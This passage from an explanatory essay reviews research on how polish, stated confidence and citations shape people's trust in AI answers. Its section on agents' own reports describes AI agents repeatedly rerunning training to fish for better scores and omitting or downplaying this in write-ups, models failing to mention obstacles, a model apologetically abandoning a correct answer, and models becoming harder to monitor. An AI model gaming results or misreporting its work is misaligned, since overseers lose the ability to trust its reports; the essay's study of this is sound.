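This standard is weaker than cue validity. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, polished answers were right 70 per cent of the time even after polish had become an empty cue, so trusting polish would still pass Reber and Unkelbach's test. A cue can also fail the test and still be highly informative. A reviewer of their paper supposed that one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements and one in a thousand false statements are fluent. A fluent statement is then true only about a quarter of the time, but that is 250 times the rate for statements in general.

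Reber and Unkelbach also give two reasons to think that fluency is some evidence of truth. First, only one figure for the height of the Great Pyramid is true and many are false, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. Second, true statements fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process. Both reasons depend on where the statements come from. A language model can build a coherent passage around a wrong figure, and if it gives the same wrong figure to many users, that figure becomes familiar too. People can learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood, but they would need some indication that it was no longer a sign of truth.

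### What polish used to cost

Polish differs from ease of reading, since a dense academic sentence can be polished and still be hard to read. Polish was a useful cue because it took the writer effort. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains this with the biologist Amotz Zahavi's 1975 handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable only if the sender has to give something up to produce it. Maynard's claim that human fluency indicates knowledge relies on the same reasoning.

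A language model can write well about subjects on which it has little or no information. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plausibility as Failure* that training mainly rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, which favours coherent and plausible writing over true statements. Almost every document in the training data shows how to form sentences, but a particular fact may appear in only a few documents or in none.

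A model can also produce other social signals without the effort they take a person. *Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) gives the example of an apology. The Ebbinghaus illusion makes two equal circles look unequal, and Mishra showed the model Claude an altered version in which one circle was larger. Claude answered correctly, but when Mishra asked whether it was sure, it apologised and switched to the wrong answer. A person who backs down like this has usually reconsidered, but a model may apologise because apologies often follow challenges in its training text. This is a single exchange, and other models may respond differently.

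Polished writing has always been an imperfect measure of knowledge. Researchers who write in a second language have to work harder to produce it, so good research could appear in awkward prose. When AI makes polish easy to produce, it removes this unfairness, along with whatever information polish gave readers about the writer's knowledge.

### Scientific manuscripts before and after ChatGPT

The largest study of such a change is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

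To detect AI use, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023, when few people had access to a capable language model, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared word frequencies in the human and AI versions, then looked for later abstracts whose wording resembled the AI versions. After authors posted their first such abstract, their output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. The increase reached 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if AI had made it easier to write in a second language.

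Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

They reversed its sign, so longer sentences and longer words gave a higher complexity score. The measure is therefore close to the opposite of processing fluency. It captures elaborate, professional-sounding prose, which earlier research had linked to scientific merit. The study does not test whether easy-to-read prose misleads anyone.

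The researchers recorded whether each preprint written since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, and used this as a proxy for quality. Their comparison of complexity with quality therefore covers about 264,000 of the 2.1 million manuscripts. AI-assisted manuscripts were more complex on average in all three repositories. Greater complexity went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones.

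The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR makes its referees' reports public even for papers it rejects, so the researchers could use reviewers' scores in place of publication. They also found the reversal when they used other measures of style, including syllables per word and the amount of promotional language, and when they controlled for field and month of posting.

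In the terms of the earlier example, complexity was a valid cue for human-written manuscripts and a reversed cue for AI-assisted ones. But a reader often cannot tell which kind a manuscript is. Suppose that 1,000 manuscripts are human-written, half of them plain and half complex, and that reviewers accept 40 per cent of the plain ones and 50 per cent of the complex ones. Another 1,000 are AI-assisted, 200 of them plain and 800 complex, and reviewers accept 50 per cent of the plain ones and 40 per cent of the complex ones. Across all 2,000, reviewers accept 43 per cent of the plain manuscripts and 44 per cent of the complex ones, so complexity is an empty cue for a reader who does not know which manuscripts are AI-assisted.

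It is hard to tell whether AI wrote a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites evidence that people struggle to distinguish AI-written self-descriptions from human ones, and that some automatic detectors often mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI text. A reader who used such a detector to decide when to distrust polished writing would penalise non-native speakers, who are already at a disadvantage when readers judge people by their polish.

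Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by publication and review scores, which are themselves the judgments of overseers. If elaborate AI prose had deceived the reviewers, the most elaborate AI-assisted papers should have scored higher, but they scored lower. The reviewers either judged the content correctly in spite of the style or recognised the style and marked it down. Either way, this is evidence against a trap for people who review a paper thoroughly. Someone who skims a preprint before any review is more vulnerable, but the study did not measure what such readers believe.

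The study does not show that AI caused the reversal. People choose whether to use AI, and those who rely on it most may be short of time or have weaker results to report. A high complexity score among AI-assisted papers could also mean that AI wrote more of the text. The detector works only on abstracts and probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily. If such errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the contrast. A more serious limit is that the data end in June 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers say that better models could amplify or reverse the effects.

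### Do explanations hide errors or expose them?

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have either property without the other, and even a faithful one can accompany a wrong answer. The paper cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that a model's explanation often persuades people when its answer is wrong.

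In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of an explanation matters. They asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion did not follow.

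Participants accepted 71 to 81 per cent of the correct answers, depending on length. They rejected an estimated 25 per cent of the wrong answers when these were short, 54 per cent when they were medium-length and 31 per cent when they were long. They did not distinguish right from wrong short answers at all, accepting about 75 per cent of the wrong ones and 72 per cent of the right ones.

The evidence for an advantage of medium length is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so there were very few at each, and the medium ones may have contained easier errors. The ranges of uncertainty also overlap. The finding that people missed many errors at every length is more secure. However, the experiment cannot show a trap, because it did not have anyone solve the questions unaided and so offers no better alternative to compare with accepting the answers.

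*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did include such comparisons. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was then 49 per cent.

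Two further experiments gave different groups different kinds of support. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time in every group that saw its answers. They counted a recovery when a participant rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one.

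| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT logic | AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
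| LSAT logic | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT logic | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw an AI explanation recovered from few errors, though the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. Accepting the AI's answers was still much better than working without AI, since a group that did so got only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles right. The low recovery rate may therefore not be the sign of a trap that it appears to be. Cohen and colleagues later calculated that a mixed policy, which was not available to participants during the experiment, would have reached 69.5 per cent. It would take the AI's answer when the AI's top option was well ahead of the next, and otherwise keep the person's.

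On the LSAT questions, people who saw AI explanations agreed more often with correct answers, recovered from more of the AI's errors, and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent. If the explanations had only made every answer more persuasive, agreement would have risen and recovery would have fallen. A likely reason for the difference from the visual task is that the premises of a logic question are on the page, so a reader can test each step of the argument, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the two experiments also used different AI models, which may account for part of the difference. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

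Oliveira and colleagues studied open-ended questions, whose answers take more work to check. In three rounds during 2025, three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The questions covered real events, then everyday problems, then things that did not exist. One chatbot described an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels and listed its outcomes. The same chatbot used 1,551 words to answer a question about the rights of bus passengers, while another used 386, and the longer answer did not give better information.

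The researchers report that evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Of these studies, this one bears most closely on the claim that polish misleads people about chatbots' answers, but it is small and mainly qualitative. The evaluators belonged to the research team, and both the questions and the rating forms changed from round to round, so the study cannot separate the effects of growing fatigue from those of harder material. It also did not compare how polished the right and wrong answers were, which a measure of cue validity would require.

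### Expert reviewers and agents' own reports

Polish seems to matter less to reviewers who know the subject closely. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) the central questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed the engineering without help and wrote up their results, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The scientists who wrote the original papers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

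These reviewers had the unusual advantage of having already worked on the same questions, and two papers are too few to estimate how often experts are misled. Still, the result agrees with the ICLR scores, in that a finished-looking paper did not persuade people who had the knowledge and time to judge its content.

Reviewers who see only an AI agent's paper are in a weaker position than those who can also examine the artifacts behind it, such as code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one AI system for reviewing papers cannot be trusted by itself. It also reports that reviewers who examined the artifacts as well as the papers found three kinds of failure.

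*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes in detail what such a check can find. Owen and Bye, working for the research group Epoch AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

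Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a higher score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

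Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. This makes them hard to judge by reading, because a reader may check each statement, find no error, and still form a false impression. In a human paper, a long description of a mechanism usually suggests that the mechanism matters. Length was a poor guide here, but the evaluation covered only one task, and the agents produced no method as good as the human one. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether agents describe successful methods differently. In agents' write-ups generally, a long description could be anything from weak evidence that a mechanism matters to evidence that it doesn't.

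A report can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

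The cue here is a clean report, one that mentions no problems. Suppose an obstacle blocks 20 of 100 tasks and the agent mentions it in 18 of them. Of the 82 clean reports, 80 (98 per cent) describe completed work. If the agent mentions the obstacle in only 10 of the blocked tasks, 80 of the 90 clean reports (89 per cent) describe completed work. A clean report is still evidence of success, since only 80 per cent of all tasks succeeded, but an overseer who trusts clean reports as much as before will approve 10 failures instead of 2.

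Owen and Bye found evidence in the agents' transcripts that was missing from the write-ups, including signs that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Displayed reasoning may become less useful to overseers, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

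## Expressed confidence

When people cannot check a claim for themselves, they often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes it as two habits combined: speakers express more confidence when they know more, and listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants, and only one of them has heard reports about both. She will probably argue for her choice more firmly, and it makes sense for her friend to give way even if she never explains her reasons.

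Trusting a confident speaker is reasonable only when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome and the speaker's confidence rises with their knowledge. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years does not share the buyer's interests. A speaker who sounds equally sure of everything may mean well, but their confidence does not indicate how much they know about a given subject.

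Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of people who were paid for good decisions. In one experiment, each pair had to find a suspect among nine photographs. One partner had a composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. They could talk but not show each other their pictures. The partner with the better evidence tended to be more confident and to prevail. A later experiment with geometric shapes produced similar effects whether the partners met face to face or sent instant messages. The heuristic therefore does not depend on voice or posture, which a chatbot's written answers lack.

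### Advisers who are confident and wrong

People can prefer confidence even when it is excessive. In experiments reported by Wake Forest University (2001), college students compared fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that 24 stocks would rise, and two thirds would rather have hired the overconfident one. But in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

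Confidence can also hurt an adviser who makes errors. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, a 2007 paper by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, found that a mistake in testimony may damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. In later experiments involving witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people judged credibility by whether a witness's confidence had been justified. The researchers argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they see evidence about the particular speaker.

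Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what happens when that evidence is hard to get. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received a fictional adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Confident advisers said they were 95 per cent sure on average, and cautious ones 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They rated the credibility of confident advisers who were wrong at 2.23 on average, compared with 2.84 for cautious advisers who were just as wrong and 4.00 for confident advisers who were right.

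In the second experiment, some of the 377 participants learned after each estimate how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize draw. Without feedback, people gave a confident adviser's estimate a weight of 0.93 and a cautious adviser's 0.60, whether or not the advice was correct. When feedback required giving up a ticket, 53 per cent of people with a cautious adviser chose it at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident adviser. Confidence thus made people less likely to seek the information that would have exposed a bad adviser. An overseer who checks only the answers that sound unsure would similarly miss the mistakes that a model states confidently.

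The way people express confidence also affects whether others blame them for being wrong. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had participants compare a confident person with a cautious one, then revealed that the confident person had performed poorly. Participants turned against people who had stated their confidence in words. They still preferred people who had shown confidence only in their manner, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since someone who speaks loudly has not said how likely they are to be right. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer in a firm tone, without saying how sure it is, might similarly escape blame, though these experiments involved only people.

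### Probabilities, stated numbers and wording

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1:

internal confidence in C = P(C) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)].

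If the letters A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.40 and 0.04, the internal confidence in C is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. When there are no answer options, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Users do not normally see these figures.

Users can see only the model's text. The model may express confidence through wording, from "I am sure" to "possibly", or state a number, such as 90 per cent, if users ask how sure it is. It generates both the wording and the number as it generates the rest of its text, so neither has to match its internal confidence.

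Any of the three can differ from the model's actual accuracy. Internal confidence can be too high, and in longer answers token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the phrasing is. Stated numbers can depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models expressed more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. The difference was largest for some wrong answers, where confidence was near zero when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60 per cent when it was presented as the model's own.

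Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages how likely a model seemed to consider its answer correct, given the phrase it used. People gave a range for each phrase, and these ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most other groups, and Japanese speakers read less into the surest ones. A model that uses these phrases consistently could therefore still give two readers different impressions of its confidence.

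Terranova and colleagues then compared the kinds of confidence in 23 openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Internal confidence was the best calibrated, followed by the share of ten repeated attempts that gave the same answer, then wording, then stated numbers. When some of the models answered without options, calibration was poor for both wording, with an error of 0.49, and token probabilities, with an error of 0.54. These were small and medium-sized models, and larger ones tended to be better calibrated.

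The text of a model's reasoning can also affect its internal confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven open models reason about multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They used one regression to find phrases associated with higher confidence and another to find phrases associated with correct answers.

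The phrases linked to confidence overlapped only partly with those linked to accuracy, and many with a strong link to confidence had almost none to accuracy. In one model, several phrases containing "hmm" or "wait" went with higher confidence, although a human reader would probably take them as signs of doubt. Empty repetitions such as "step step" were also linked to confidence in several models. These findings concern the models' own confidence, and the study did not test how readers respond to the phrases.

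Ozaki and colleagues argue that the phrases cause some of the overconfidence. When they told the models to avoid five of the phrases most strongly linked to confidence, calibration error fell in six of the seven models. But it also fell in five of the seven when they told the models to use such phrases, so adding instructions may explain part of the change. The two sets of phrases partly overlap whether or not this causal claim is true.

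### What users believe about a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) provides the most direct comparison between a model's internal confidence and its users' beliefs. The study used multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and short trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence, then had it explain its answer in writing. Participants saw the question and the explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Across the two main experiments, 301 people judged 40 questions each.

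In the first experiment, participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The participants' estimates of whether the answers were correct were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants believed the answers too readily. They were also much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the discrimination scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

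| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities thus held useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the reader. The amount by which participants overestimated the models' accuracy is harder to generalise, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of internal confidence. This probably made wrong answers more common than participants expected. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right on only 55 and 50 per cent of their questions. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

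The second experiment varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation. Explanations were long, short or missing, in which case participants saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The researchers balanced these versions across the questions, so neither the wording nor the length indicated whether an answer was right. Participants were still more confident when the wording was surer, and when explanations were long rather than short. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

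This is good evidence that participants relied on cues, but they could not have known that the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to accuracy. It is normally sensible to believe a speaker who says "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination improved. Relying on length is harder to defend, because participants could read the additional text and it did not help them.

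The experiment also does not show a trap, because the participants had nothing better to rely on. After judging each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so believing the model too much did them little harm. It would do more harm to an overseer who could look the answer up or ask an expert. Even accurate confidence may not help people without such alternatives. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which displayed confidence scores improved the calibration of users' trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

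### Measurements on newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and developers publish little about calibration in their successors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the reports released with recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It describes the GPT-4 report as an exception because it documented how preference training affects calibration, and notes that later releases did not do the same. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who usually ask a model to state its confidence as a number because they cannot see its internal probabilities.

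In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does, though there are large differences between models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. The questions involved mathematics, physical scenes, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent can expect a score of 0.25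 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, which scored 0.1875. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, but it was right more often when it stated higher confidence. One volunteer is weak evidence for a comparison with people, but the spread among the models shows that stated confidence can be a good cue in one model and a bad one in another.

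Two newer models differed in the same way when they answered questions about financial documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions, three times each, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of at least 90. Its scores averaged 98.5, and 83 per cent of the answers were right. Scores that vary so little cannot help an overseer decide which answers to check. Of the 97 answers to which Fable 5 gave a score of 90 or more, 95 per cent were right, compared with 65 per cent of the 20 answers it scored in the 80s.

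Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also ran the test with the relevant documents hidden among many others. In this version, 72 per cent of the wrong answers across the six models had a stated confidence of at least 80. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about half. Confident errors remained common under every method of scoring.

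On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is no guide to whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify the author of an answer by age. In five of them, confidence either was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so the number mostly indicated which model had produced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had 18 models label their confidence as high, medium or low, and found that the labels did not predict correct answers in its data, so an overseer could not use them to find wrong ones. The labels did predict how much a model's explanation helped others anticipate its behaviour.

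These studies all explicitly asked for confidence. In ordinary use, most people see only the wording of the answer. Terranova and colleagues measured wording, but in much weaker models than the ones people now use most. Little research has measured whether frontier models' everyday answers are less likely to be correct when they contain hedges.

### Inflated confidence can still be informative

A model can overstate its chances and still be more confident where it is more likely to succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found this pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving, and it gave a probability for each before attempting them all. The researchers excluded problems that were badly stated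 or already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, which left 87. Its probabilities implied it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high in every band, but a solved problem had a 71 per cent chance of having a higher forecast than an unsolved one. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those rated highest. The evidence for this ranking is limited because there were only nine successes, some with closely related proofs. The forecasts were also made before any attempt, and confidence in a finished answer may behave differently.

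Inflated confidence can still show an overseer which answers to check, as long as the less confident answers are wrong more often. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It states 95 per cent confidence in 600, of which 540 are correct, and 85 per cent in the other 400, of which 240 are correct. Both numbers are too high, and an overseer who takes them literally may decide that 85 per cent is good enough and check nothing. But an overseer who checks only the 400 less confident answers will find 160 of the 220 errors. If confidence were an empty cue, the same 400 checks would find about 88 errors, as many as checking answers at random, and if it were reversed, they would find fewer.

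An overseer can correct for inflation just by lowering the numbers, while keeping the model's ranking of its answers. But the right correction depends on the model and the task. In the test with only the relevant documents, scores in the 90s needed almost no reduction for Fable 5 but about 16 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the open problems, a stated chance in the 80s from Sol Ultra corresponded to an actual chance of less than 40 per cent. Someone who learns how much to lower one model's scores may therefore trust the next model too much or too little.

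## Citations and reference style

Readers can look up a citation, unlike a firm tone or a hedge. In human writing, a citation used to be evidence that the author had found a source. It also told doubtful readers where to check, so an author who made up a source risked being caught.

Citations were never fully reliable. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) mentions earlier studies that found errors in 20 per cent of published citations and estimated that 80 per cent of authors cite works without reading the full text. But the cited works usually existed, because even careless authors had copied the references from somewhere, whereas a language model can write a perfectly formatted reference to a work that doesn't exist.

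### How models produce references

A model can write a reference from memory, the same way it writes anything else. References have a rigid form (authors, title, journal, year, pages), and the training text contains so many of them that the model gets the form right even for papers it has retained little about. The most probable continuation is usually the true one for a famous paper, but for an obscure paper the model may fill the slots with plausible surnames and a plausible title, producing a reference that is partly or completely invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9 to 91.4 per cent of references were invented, depending on the model and the date.

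Language models still differ widely in how many of their references can be found in a bibliographic database. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the references in 1,746 computational linguistics papers with references that language models generated for the same papers. Depending on the model, between 39.5 and 81.9 per cent of the generated references matched a database record. Human references matched at a high rate under the same procedure, so the lower rates come from the models rather than the procedure, though some of the unmatched references may be garbled versions of real ones.

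Many systems now use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to those pages. A linked page normally exists, but it may not support the sentence beside the link, because the model may add a claim from memory or overstate the page's claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats nonexistent sources and sources that do not support the claim as separate failures.

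A source can also be real but have little to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) audited twenty literature surveys written by each of several AI research systems. InternAgent-1.5 had only five invented references, but about 40 per cent of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. A program that checks only whether sources exist would accept all of these unrelated references.

Retrieval reduces how often AI tools invent material but does not eliminate the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that use retrieval still produced false material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

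### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned ChatGPT answers of at most three sentences. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as small numerals that showed a web address when the participant hovered the mouse over them.

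After ChatGPT finished an answer, the website searched Google for relevant pages and attached the top results as sources, though ChatGPT had not used them. For some participants, it instead attached random web addresses from the results for other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations differed significantly from the group without, but not from each other. The increase is small, and people already trusted the answers a good deal without citations.

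The effect of random citations is less clear. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones. This puts answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. However, they directly compared random citations with none only when participants had checked the random citations. Trust in answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73 for answers without citations.

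It is also unclear why random citations lowered trust. Participants could recognise one only by hovering over it, and they hovered on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 per cent). For hovering alone to explain the 0.27-point drop, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points, and it did not fall nearly that much. The analysis also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Part of the drop may therefore be a chance difference between groups.

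Ding and colleagues call hovering "checking", but the website did not record whether anyone opened or read a source. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. This may only be because they checked answers they already doubted, which is how the researchers interpret it. More surprisingly, participants who hovered over a random citation did not trust the answers that followed any less. They may not have realised from the address alone that the page was irrelevant.

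### Votes for answers with more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices on a much larger scale. For seven weeks in spring 2025, users of a public website put questions to two anonymous models with web search, saw the answers side by side and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a strength and each feature of an answer, such as its number of citations, a coefficient β:

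P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the difference in strength between the two models plus, for each feature, β times the difference between the two answers on a normalised scale. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, so users tended to prefer answers with more of them.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit higher on the normalised scale for supporting citations would therefore have a 57.2 per cent chance of winning, compared with 56.7 per cent for irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

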